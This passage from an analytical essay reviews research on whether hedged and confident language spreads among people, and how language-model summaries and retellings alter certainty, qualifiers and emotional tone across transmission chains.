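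A faithful model can still be consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. To users, an honest mistake looks like any other confident error, and the witness experiments suggest that those who catch one may punish it just as harshly.

Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users prefer decisive replies and may take constant hedging for incompetence. They answer that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, where people may want invention. They add that in long answers, a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the rest. Poelitz's results support the second point, since they also suggest that a few well-placed hedges work best. A flag in the middle of a sentence is also harder to crop from a screenshot than a caveat at the end.

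Neither point helps with a short factual question, where the whole answer may be "probably 1850". Nahar's participants preferred false answers to refusals on questions of roughly this kind, but they never saw a hedged guess. If a hedged guess satisfied people nearly as much as an unhedged one, the objection would be much weaker.

### Copying what pays

Even if calibrated systems serve their users better, other people have to copy them before the advantage can spread. In payoff-biased copying, people copy whoever gets the best results. The improvement in professional Go after AlphaGo suggests that people will also copy a machine that gets better results. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this idea with 1,155 participants in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025). They proposed that a machine's discovery will last in a human population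 if people seldom make the discovery themselves, can learn it from others, and can easily see its advantage.

Participants chose ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid early losses. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, which had practised on 1,000 networks, compared with six for the humans. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, and later recorded some games for the next generation. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

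Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. Nine of these 15 populations kept the strategy in every later generation, long after the machines had gone, and the other six lost it after a while. Many people in the mixed populations understood the strategy, since between 30% and 50% could describe it in writing.

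Brinkmann and colleagues then simulated the process with agents that copied either the best performer or a random one. When agents copied at random, adding machines no longer helped the strategy survive. The machines' benefit therefore depended on visible scores, which shared chatbot answers don't usually have.

### The hidden payoff of calibration

Calibration only partly meets the three conditions. Phrases such as "I'm not certain" are easy to learn, but knowing when to use them is hard, so people and companies could copy the phrases without being calibrated. The advantage of calibration is also hard to see.

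The invented chatbot from the first section is right on 98% of its 80 flat answers and 60% of its 20 hedged ones. If a rival gave the same 100 answers but stated them all flatly, both would be right about 90 times, so anyone who counted only correct answers would rank them equally.

The difference appears when users act on the hedges. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and catches any error, and each uncaught error wastes ten minutes. A user of the first chatbot spends 20 minutes checking the 20 hedged answers and loses about 16 to errors in the rest, or 36 in total. A user of the rival doesn't know which answers to check. Checking all of them takes 100 minutes, and checking none wastes about 96. Calibration saves roughly an hour, but the user experiences it as 20 interruptions and would notice the saving only by keeping records on both chatbots.

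A bluffing system's mistakes are easier to notice. If a user learns the truth about ten unhedged answers, the chance of having caught at least one error is about 64% with the bluffing system and 18% with the calibrated one. After a single unhedged answer, the chances are about 10% and 2%. Regular users who get feedback could therefore learn to prefer the calibrated system fairly quickly, but people who see only one answer could not. This learning is most plausible in work such as programming, where code often fails visibly.

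### Screenshots without a track record

People who see a shared screenshot are usually in that second position. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how much they can tell from the screenshot alone. Each of 5,151 American AI users studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

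Participants rated correct answers barely more accurate than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. Some screenshots also indicated that the chatbot's confidence was high or low, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the indicated confidence affected people's judgements about as much as correctness did.

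Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The fall was somewhat larger when the signal had shown high confidence. The witness experiments would lead us to expect this penalty for confident error, but it came only after the researchers had told participants that the answer was wrong.

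People could check an answer before sharing it. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same team, 52% said one reason they check AI information is to make sure of the facts before passing them on. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always verified answers, and people may overstate how much they check. Checking before sharing would also favour accurate answers more than hedged ones, because someone who has confirmed a claim can honestly leave out the "probably" when repeating it.

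A chatbot's track record can also reach new people by word of mouth. A regular user might tell colleagues that one chatbot is good at admitting when it is guessing, and they could switch to it without testing it themselves. The choice of product then spreads as a norm of use, and the calibrated answers spread with it.

Viewers of a post that mocks a chatbot's blunder also learn that the answer was wrong, and the more confident the chatbot sounded, the more the post should damage its reputation. But viewers see only the failures, not how many answers the chatbot gave in total. If two chatbots make mistakes at the same rate but one has ten times as many users, the more popular one will produce about ten times as many blunders to post.

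## Whether hedged language spreads less than confident language

The four views make different predictions about hedged language. If content biases determine what spreads, hedged answers should spread poorly, because doubt is neither frightening nor social. If usefulness determines it, justified doubt should spread well wherever readers find out who was right. If sharers' goals determine it, hedged answers should spread among some audiences but not others. If users mainly copy personas that encourage copying, hedging itself should matter little.

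Researchers have mostly tested whether hedged language spreads less by counting words such as "perhaps" in posts and comparing readers' reactions. They studied posts by people and companies and didn't look for AI-written text, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference.

### Doubt in newspaper comments

In *Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions*, Evans, Stavrova and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.9 million reader comments posted on the *New York Times* website in early 2017 and early 2018. The 1.4 million comments that responded directly to an article received an average of 26 recommendations from other readers, but about half got five or fewer.

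Evans and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. The confidence heuristic, people's tendency to trust those who sound sure, would favour confident comments. But where readers are wary of fakes, as with online restaurant reviews, expressing doubt can make a writer seem genuine.

They measured doubt with two word lists. Software calculated the percentage of each comment's words that were tentative, such as "maybe" (T), and the percentage that were certain, such as "always" (C). The doubt score is

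D = (T + (100 − C)) / 2

so a comment with equal numbers of tentative and certain words scores 50. As a check, the researchers asked 400 Americans to write about an issue on which they felt either doubtful or confident. The doubtful texts averaged 51.7 and the confident ones 50.2, so the score does pick up real doubt. But it can't distinguish writers who are unsure of their own opinion from writers who firmly distrust somebody else. One of the paper's examples of a doubtful comment calls something "probably the right thing" and then says flatly that the writer doesn't trust Donald Trump with such decisions.

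Comments that were one standard deviation more doubtful got 7.0% fewer recommendations. Only three of the 38 other psychological features of language that the researchers tested had a larger effect. The difference was 4.8% after they controlled for length, complexity, tone, newspaper section and other factors.

Tentative words, such as "perhaps", had a stronger association with recommendations than words expressing certainty, such as "definitely". An increase of one standard deviation in tentative words was associated with about 7.2% fewer recommendations, while the same increase in words expressing certainty was associated with only 1.8% more.

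One standard deviation in tentative words is about three extra words per hundred. In the same model, one extra "perhaps" in a 100-word comment would be associated with about 2% fewer recommendations. A long chatbot answer with a single caveat at the end would score low on this measure of tentativeness, but a paragraph that qualifies every sentence could easily score high.

A one-standard-deviation increase in doubt went with 5.4% fewer recommendations on political articles, compared with 7.5% fewer on other articles. Evans and colleagues suggest that readers may be more accepting of doubt in politics, though they didn't test this. The result fits poorly with the idea that political audiences are especially hard on doubt, but people who comment on a newspaper's website aren't quite the same as a group of political allies.

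Replies to doubtful comments were also calmer, containing about 2% fewer emotional words, with less anger and sadness but slightly more anxiety. If people prefer to share material that provokes strong emotions, this calming effect could be one reason hedged text spreads less.

The study can't show that hedging itself makes readers less likely to recommend a comment. People who hedge may also have less striking opinions, and the analysis didn't control for how early a comment appeared, even though earlier comments have more time to collect recommendations.

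### Certainty in brand posts

Companies' social media posts show a similar pattern. Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021), in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, found that brand messages on Facebook and Twitter got more likes, comments and shares when they contained words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". Pezzuti's *Expressing Certainty in Social Media Messages Engages Consumers* reports that the sample had more than 15,000 messages. One of its examples, a McDonald's post that read "The complete package", got 26,066 likes. The post makes no claim that anyone could doubt, so the word list seems to measure emphasis as well as certainty.

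Two experiments support a causal link. In one of Pezzuti's examples, some participants saw an advertisement warning them not to let a computer crash "ruin everything" and recommending "the absolute best in data storage". Others saw a version with "ruin things" and "the best". Those who saw the emphatic version were more inclined to like, comment on and share it.

Pezzuti and colleagues attribute this to perceived power. Powerful people tend to speak with certainty, so a brand that does the same seems more powerful, and consumers want to interact with powerful brands. The effect was stronger among people who accept and expect power to be distributed unequally in society. If users see AI companies the same way, a chatbot's confident answer might also make them more inclined to interact with it.

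However, the experiments compared emphatic wording with plain wording, and neither advertisement contained a hedge, so the results don't show that hedging makes people less willing to share. The experiments also measured what people said they would do with an advertisement, which may not predict what they would do with an answer to a medical question.

Saying that a factual claim is certain can make it less convincing. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 participants, who often trusted a plain statement more than one described as certain. In the first study, one man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the man who simply gave the distance seemed more confident. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that claiming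 to be certain implies that somebody might disagree, or that the speaker is relying on judgement instead of facts.

This agrees with the finding by Wu and colleagues that plain AI responses changed people's beliefs more than emphatic ones did. If people share what they find credible, the AI answers that spread most may be plain statements with neither "perhaps" nor "undoubtedly".

### Uncertain posts on X

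Two studies of X by the independent researcher Mohamed Soufan seem to contradict this, because uncertain posts got more reactions of every kind. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) examined 16,695 posts about Lebanon from a 35-day period. Posts with at least one of 60 markers of uncertainty averaged 82% more replies, 65% more reposts and 47% more likes than the rest. After controls for length, links and verified accounts, they had about 25% more reactions in total.

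Soufan's *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (2026) repeated the test on 2,258 English posts from 8 to 10 April 2026. The table shows the difference in average reactions between uncertain posts and other posts, before any controls.

| Topic | Posts | Replies | Reposts | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policy | 629 | +122% | +30% | +96% |
| Inflation | 934 | +22% | +62% | +20% |
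| US politics | 695 | +132% | +20% | +10% |
| All three together | 2,258 | +82% | +13% | +3% |

The combined figure for reposts is lower than the figure for any single topic because Federal Reserve posts got far fewer reposts than political ones and were more often uncertain (44%, compared with 29% of posts on inflation and 30% of those on politics). If both groups had the same mix of topics, uncertain posts would have about 25% more reposts. Soufan writes that replies showed the largest difference on every topic, but on inflation the difference in reposts was almost three times the difference in replies.

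With controls for topic, length and links, uncertain posts had about 13% more replies, compared with 82% more in the raw data. Soufan attributes the drop to the controls, but a more likely reason is that the statistical model used a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of a few hugely popular posts. For all reactions combined, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to rule out no difference. Soufan did not model reposts separately, so the 13% difference in reposts is not adjusted for topic, length or links.

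A bigger problem is that the word list mixes hedges such as "may" and "probably" with question marks, "who's behind" and rumour words such as "reportedly" and "sources say". Someone who asks a question invites replies, and rumour words often accompany breaking news, which people share because it is new. The results may therefore reflect the effects of questions and rumours more than those of hedged claims.

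In the Arabic study, a native speaker checked 200 posts and agreed with only 47% of those the list had classified as uncertain. Nobody checked the English list this way. Soufan argues that such errors would hide part of the true effect. That is right if the errors are random, but not if the list misclassifies breaking news as uncertain. Neither study controlled for follower numbers, so large news accounts that often write "reportedly" could produce much the same pattern. The three days of news in April also might not resemble a quieter week.

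### Approval, replies and reposts

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when likes, replies and reposts are considered separately. *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (American Marketing Association, 2023) makes the general point that findings about one type of engagement may not apply to another.

| Reaction | Usual meaning | Does it bring the text to new readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or like | Approval | Only indirectly, if the site displays popular posts more prominently |
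| Reply | A wish to answer, correct or ask | Only indirectly, if the site promotes busy discussions |
| Repost | Willingness to pass the post on | Yes, with its hedges intact |
| Retelling | Willingness to pass the claim on | Yes, but perhaps without its hedges |

A doubtful post leaves readers something to add, so they may well reply to it more and approve of it less. So Evans's result on recommendations and Soufan's on replies can both be right. But this can't explain why Soufan's uncertain posts also had more likes and reposts. Differences in topic, or the questions and rumours in the word list, explain that better.

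Recommending a comment also differs from copying it. A recommended comment stays under the same article, where only people who open that page will see it. Recommendations make it more visible there, and Evans and colleagues point out that a small early advantage can grow as other readers follow the crowd. But a comment could collect thousands of recommendations without anyone repeating it elsewhere, and someone might quote a comment to a friend without recommending it. The 7% therefore measures a difference in approval, and the difference in copying could be larger, smaller, or in the opposite direction.

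### Hedged claims about science and health

Reposting scientific and medical claims is closer to sharing a chatbot's advice. Xie and Liu (2022), in *Identifying features of source and message that influence the retweeting*, studied 4,396 posts by Chinese public health agencies on the social network Weibo early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They report that people reposted messages about uncertainty less often, such as one about recovered patients who unexpectedly tested positive again. This finding deserves almost no weight, because only 12 posts were of this kind and the paper gives the ratio of the repost rates as −16.2, although a ratio of two rates can't be negative.

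An experiment on medical news suggests instead that hedged language may spread more. In *Check the Report and Comments*, Zeng, Wu and Atkin showed 824 Facebook users a news report with or without hedges. Participants found the hedged report more credible, and those who found a report more credible were more likely to share it. Readers may expect careful wording in medical news, so they could see hedges there as a sign of good journalism.

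Li and Fu (2026), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, gave 182 Chinese students five false claims from a fact-checking website. Some students saw a named source and an exact number in each claim, while others saw a vague source such as "some experts", a vague quantity such as "several", or both. Students recognised the claims as false 55% of the time when both details were precise and 77% of the time when both were vague. But vagueness made no clear difference to how willing they were to share the claims.

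The students judged whether each claim was true just before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them more careful than they would be online. Vagueness also isn't the same as doubt, since a claim like "Some experts have proved it" is vague but confident.

The kind of uncertainty seems to matter too. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that most of the negative effects came from uncertainty presented as disagreement among scientists. People might therefore respond better to an AI answer that gives a range of likely values than to one that reports disagreement among experts.

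A hedged source can also spread without its hedges. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) found less certain language in scientific papers mentioned on Twitter than in papers that weren't. However, people may have chosen those papers for their topics rather than their hedging, and then described them more boldly. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) found that some reports of scientific findings expressed more certainty than the original papers. This happened at similar rates in tweets and science news, and the reports that added certainty often made broader claims too.

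### How much doubt a hedge conveys

Readers respond differently to different hedges, though word lists treat them all alike. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by Oba and Berger, reports an experiment in which 111 people chose between two articles, one of which took longer to read for the same pay. Each participant saw a comment recommending the longer article. When the comment read "This will be a great article", 63% chose the longer one. "I believe this will be a great article" worked equally well, but only 20% chose the longer article when the comment used "I guess" instead.

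A second experiment compared "Looks like this will be a great article" with "Looks to me like this will be a great article". The first persuaded 44% of readers, the second 63%, and the version without a hedge 68%. The difference between the two hedges could be due to chance, but in larger experiments in the same paper, personal hedges were also more persuasive than impersonal ones.

Oba and Berger explain both results by how confident the speaker seems. "I believe" suggests the claim is more likely to be true than "I guess" does, and "to me" suggests the speaker stands behind it. A hedge that conveyed more confidence made a trusted mechanic more persuasive about a used car, but it made no difference when the speaker knew little about cars.

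According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, the published version of this research also found that personal hedges helped less when the speaker was a brand. A chatbot is hard to classify because it writes "I think" like a person but belongs to a company. In a screenshot of its answer, "I" refers to the chatbot, but if users paste the text into their own posts, "I believe" becomes their own endorsement, and some may delete it for that reason.

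These experiments measured whether people took advice, which doesn't necessarily mean they would pass it on. But the results suggest that a chatbot could express moderate doubt without losing much influence if it worded the doubt well. Studies that treat "I believe" and "I guess" as equivalent can't detect this effect of wording.

### Justified and needless doubt

None of these studies measures calibration. Evans and colleagues scored the wording of comments but didn't check whether the writers had good reason to be unsure, and many of the comments were opinions that can't be marked right or wrong. Soufan didn't check which rumours were true. Li and Fu studied only false claims, so their study can't show how readers treat true claims that are stated cautiously.

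Calibrated speakers would lose little if readers disliked only needless hedges. But an average across 1.4 million comments can't show whether readers also dislike justified hedges.

Readers may also interpret a chatbot's hedges differently from a person's. A commenter's "perhaps" may be a sign of how much that person knows. If a chatbot adds the same disclaimer to every answer, readers learn almost nothing from it and might ignore it, even though they would trust a hesitant person less. Or they might find it irritating and prefer an answer without it.

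### What a 7% penalty would do

Suppose Evans's figures did apply to copying, and half the copies of a claim were hedged at the start. The selection formula then gives the hedged share after any number of rounds. The table shows these shares if nobody adds or removes a hedge, and includes Soufan's raw difference in reposts for comparison.

| How often people copy the hedged version, relative to the confident one | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
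|---|---|---|---|
| 7% less often (Evans, no controls) | 48% | 33% | 10% |
| 4.8% less often (Evans, all controls) | 49% | 38% | 19% |
| 2.3% less often (one extra tentative word in 100) | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 13.4% more often (Soufan, raw reposts) | 53% | 78% | 98% |

With a 7% penalty, the odds that a copy is hedged after ten rounds are 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48 to 1, a share of 33%. None of the rows is a forecast. These data don't establish which version people prefer to copy, because Evans and Soufan compared different posts on different subjects, not hedged and confident versions of the same claim, and their results point in opposite directions.

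A 7% penalty would hardly show if 10,000 people reposted a screenshot directly from one account, because that is only one round of copying. A claim passed between family group chats might go through ten rounds and lose hedges along the way. If one in 20 hedged copies also lost its hedge in each round, the hedged share after ten rounds would be about 18%, compared with 33% from the 7% penalty alone.

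## Whether language models keep or remove human content biases

People ask language models to summarise articles, simplify medical reports or polish posts before sharing them, and some software passes text from one model to another without anyone reading it in between. Models will reinforce human content biases if they favour the same content as people do. They could weaken those biases by turning everything into the same measured prose, but this could also erase the difference between firm and doubtful claims.

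### ChatGPT in place of people

Researchers can test whether a language model keeps or removes human content biases by replacing the people in a transmission chain with the model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did this in 2023, using material from five human experiments, including those on gossip, negative events and product dangers. They used the ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They prompted ChatGPT to summarise a story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary. They then used the same prompt on the resulting summary, and once more on the next, so that each chain had three summaries. They ran five chains per experiment.

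ChatGPT favoured the same content as people in all five. Each coefficient in the table is a difference in the proportion of information that survived, so 0.321 means that the proportion was about 32 percentage points higher for social information.

| Favoured content | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 0.058 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
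| Social information | Non-social information | 0.321 |
| Threats from a product | Its other drawbacks and neutral facts | 0.523 |
| Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive details in invented creation myths | Other details in the myths | 0.076 |

ChatGPT, like people, also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively (0.183), for example by describing a man who takes an old woman's bag as a thief. The sizes of these effects don't show which bias is strongest, because each experiment used different material. Most experiments also used a single story, and five chains from one story show only that ChatGPT treated that story consistently.

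Most of the change came in the first summary, and the later summaries mostly repeated that one. Once the model has cut a story to its main points, another request for a shorter version leaves it little to delete. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that one summary, which is all most users ask for, is therefore enough to produce the biases. They didn't test other prompts, but suggest that asking a model to elaborate on a story or make it funny might produce more change along the chain.

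ChatGPT's biases differed from people's in two ways. It kept gossip better than ordinary social interactions, whereas the original participants had kept both about equally well. It also favoured stereotypes from the first summary, whereas people at first remembered the unexpected details better. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's biases to its training text, which human biases had already shaped as people preserved and repeated threats and scandals.

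*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and ChatGPT retold 116 short stories under the same instructions. In each of three retellings, 55–60% of the words and concepts in the human versions were new, while ChatGPT changed little after its first version. In one story, a lonely old man wants to talk politics with his neighbours, who make the excuse that they have work to do. ChatGPT misread the excuse as the neighbours' real reason and repeated the error in all three versions. In the human chain, the man's wife ends up avoiding him because they fight over politics, a detail that is not in the original.

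### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the five experiments on a recent model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of the biases to persist, because companies train models to avoid harmful output and few people would consider a preference for gossip harmful. That is plausible, but biases can vary between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested several models for another human bias, the tendency to believe claims one has seen before, and found four patterns of behaviour. At least one model was instead slightly sceptical of repeated claims.

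Newer studies have examined qualifiers, which the 2023 experiments didn't measure. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader than it was: dropping a quantity, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. In an invented example, "the drug helped 60% of patients in the trial" becomes "the drug helps patients".

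In summaries of clinical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for experts who summarised the same articles for a medical journal's digest. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Claude models did comparatively well throughout. Asking models for accuracy didn't reduce overgeneralisation, and in summaries of abstracts it was associated with slightly more. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, so some may have been true, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that the original claimed less.

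### Measuring an attractor

Small changes like these might cancel out over many retellings or add up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, developed a way to tell. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, and each model processed its own output 50 times. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

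final = I + s × initial

Texts stay as far apart as they started if s is 1, and all end in the same place if s is 0. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text closer to one point, called the attractor. Its position is I / (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.25, the attractor is at 0.4 and has a strength of 0.75. A text that starts at 0.8 ends its first chain at 0.5 and would end a second at 0.425.

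Perez and colleagues measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). Toxicity had the strongest attractor, which was close to zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. When the models only had to rephrase, the texts largely kept their original mix of positive and negative tone, so a model can remove abusive language from bad news without making the news more positive.

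The strength of attraction depended heavily on the instructions. It was weakest when the models were asked to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they were asked to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they were asked to continue it. A model's own tendencies therefore affect the text more when someone asks a chatbot for "a post inspired by this article" than when they ask for a paraphrase.

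Repeated retelling can also have different effects from a single retelling. With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic. None of these measurements covered certainty.

### A hundred retellings of news and doubt

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) did measure certainty, and it used much longer chains. At each of 100 steps, a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was told to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent. Each step was a fresh call with no memory of earlier ones. A final step rewrote the result for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains for each condition.

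One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 pieces of information in it, and about nine survived. Most of the loss occurred within 20 retellings, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, and the cost usually did. Half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling. Rewriting the text for a human reader restored almost none of the lost information.

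The researchers counted only two hedges, a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a remark that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". The article's claims, such as that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared just as fast. When a whole sentence disappears, the loss of its hedge doesn't make a claim sound too certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that many assertions remained after their hedges were lost, which would make those assertions sound more certain, but a count of missing hedges can't show how often that happened.

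A more direct test used ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most hedged called the evidence "a tentative observation", and the most assertive called weight loss "a biological certainty". The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they had converged near 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest. The hedged versions had gained up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.6.

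We can roughly apply the measure from Perez and colleagues to these averages. The five more hedged versions started 3.06 points below the five more assertive ones and ended 0.25 points below them. That gives an s of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92, so very little of the original difference in confidence remained.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call 4.4 a "default certainty". But all ten versions were about sweeteners, so 4.4 may instead reflect the model's estimate of how strong the evidence about sweeteners is. If so, texts about gravity or ghosts would converge on different levels of certainty. Testing this would require texts on several topics, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

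Writers can also express caution by saying that people disagree. One text about data privacy presented three points of view and said that each involved trade-offs. The final texts kept an average of 0.9 of the three views, and only 59% still mentioned trade-offs. The model often replaced wording like "one perspective emphasizes" with a neat framework of principles.

### What happens to strong feelings

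In the same study, Gemini also muted intense emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts announcing a move to Seattle for a new job, ranging from a flat statement to one with capital letters and happy tears. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The next most intense, whose writer was "thrilled but honestly kind of terrified", fell from 5.05 to 1.50 and ended calmer than a post that had started mild.

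A second set of posts expressed five different emotions about the same move. Another model judged the dominant emotion, and the table shows how often it was still the original one.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps between AI agents | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

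Anxiety and anger persisted through 100 retellings and then often turned into hope in the one step that addressed a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful leads it to reassure people. Chains that never address a human reader would not show this effect.

They attribute the other differences to complexity, arguing that anger, anxiety and joy are basic emotions while disgust involves moral judgement. This explanation is doubtful because psychologists usually count disgust as a basic emotion too. The events in the posts may matter more. The angry writer's employer had forced them out, which sounds bad even when reported calmly. The disgusted writer was leaving a hated company for a new job, which is good news once the insults are removed, and most of the disgusted posts (61%) turned hopeful. With only one post per emotion, though, the study can't separate the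 effect of the emotion from the effect of the events.

### Why hedges vanish while boasts are toned down

Removing words that express the writer's attitude could explain both the rapid loss of hedges and the toning down of overconfident text. Cutting "perhaps theoretically" makes a hedged claim sound more certain, while cutting "irrefutable fact" makes a boast sound less certain. The two results may also seem to conflict because one measurement counts particular phrases and the other scores a whole passage.

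Such a habit would mostly make ordinary scientific writing sound more certain, because that writing contains many hedges and few boasts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real sentences, 397 of them reporting scientific findings and 800 taken from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased the sentences or rewrote them for the public, and a sixth judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. The sixth model's judgements matched the average of human annotators better than a typical annotator's did.

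As in the sweetener texts, certainty moved in both directions, but most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five strengthened 50–75% of the scientific findings that had sounded uncertain, and the models weakened 20–50% of those that had sounded certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

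Belem and colleagues also tested whether models move claims towards their own beliefs, which might explain the convergence on sweeteners. They found no meaningful link between a model's belief about a finding and how it changed the finding's stated certainty. This makes a general stylistic tendency a more likely explanation, although they tested single rewrites, not chains of 100.

Larger models still changed the certainty of many findings when they rewrote them as news, but not all in the same direction.

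| Model | Made the finding more certain | Made it less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so rewriting by a model doesn't have to inflate confidence. Belem and colleagues found that human journalists also changed certainty, in 24% of their news versions of the same findings, compared with 44–75% for the five smaller models. This is only a rough comparison because the journalists had other aims and more context.

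The style of a hedge may also affect whether it survives. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If English works the same way, a doctor's spoken "I'm not totally sure, but" is more likely to be removed than a written "may".

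### Why bad events survive while emotion fades

The finding that ChatGPT favours negative and social content is compatible with the muting of emotion, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which facts survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara also measured tone. A summary can keep the thief and the sick passenger, drop the pleasant surprises, and describe the events in a flat, businesslike tone.

Breithaupt's stories fit this explanation. Their writers were told to avoid words such as "happy" and "sad", so they had to convey the emotion through events. Readers' emotional ratings stayed stable over three retellings by ChatGPT. In the posts about Seattle, much of the intensity came from capitals, exclamation marks and exaggeration, which a model can delete without losing a fact.

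Models don't always make text calmer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit student essays about self-driving cars, and the edits roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language. The task probably explains the difference, since improving an argument encourages stronger wording than passing on the important parts of a message.

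Abdulhai and colleagues also found that a model's help can make people's own positions more neutral. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let some of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But a more neutral position isn't necessarily better calibrated, and edits can also reverse an opinion. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Asked to correct only the grammar, a model changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages.

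Threats seem to keep their advantage even when alarming language is removed. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The arguments from safety and free speech survived much better than those from education and reputation. Readers of the final version rated the importance of safety at 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.00 among readers of the original. The two groups' ratings of free speech hardly differed.

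### How people judged the relayed texts

To test how such changes affect readers, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either an original text or a version that had gone through 100 steps and the final rewrite. About 200 people took part for each type of content. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most people in the second group still knew the cost and the level of public support, but only 1% could name the councilman who had voted against the plan and was the source of the article's main doubts. This group noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less informative.

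The relayed sweetener texts made a better impression. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Hedged original | Hedged text after relay | Assertive original | Assertive text after relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Confidence seems appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

People became more willing to share both texts after the chain rewrote them, even though it made the hedged text more confident and the assertive text less so. They were also about equally willing to share the two originals. The removal of hedges may therefore not explain the increase. Readers may prefer a moderate tone, or just cleaner prose. The hedged original was much clumsier than a good careful answer, with phrases such as "might theoretically lead to", so the experiment can't show how people would react to the loss of one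 well-placed "may".

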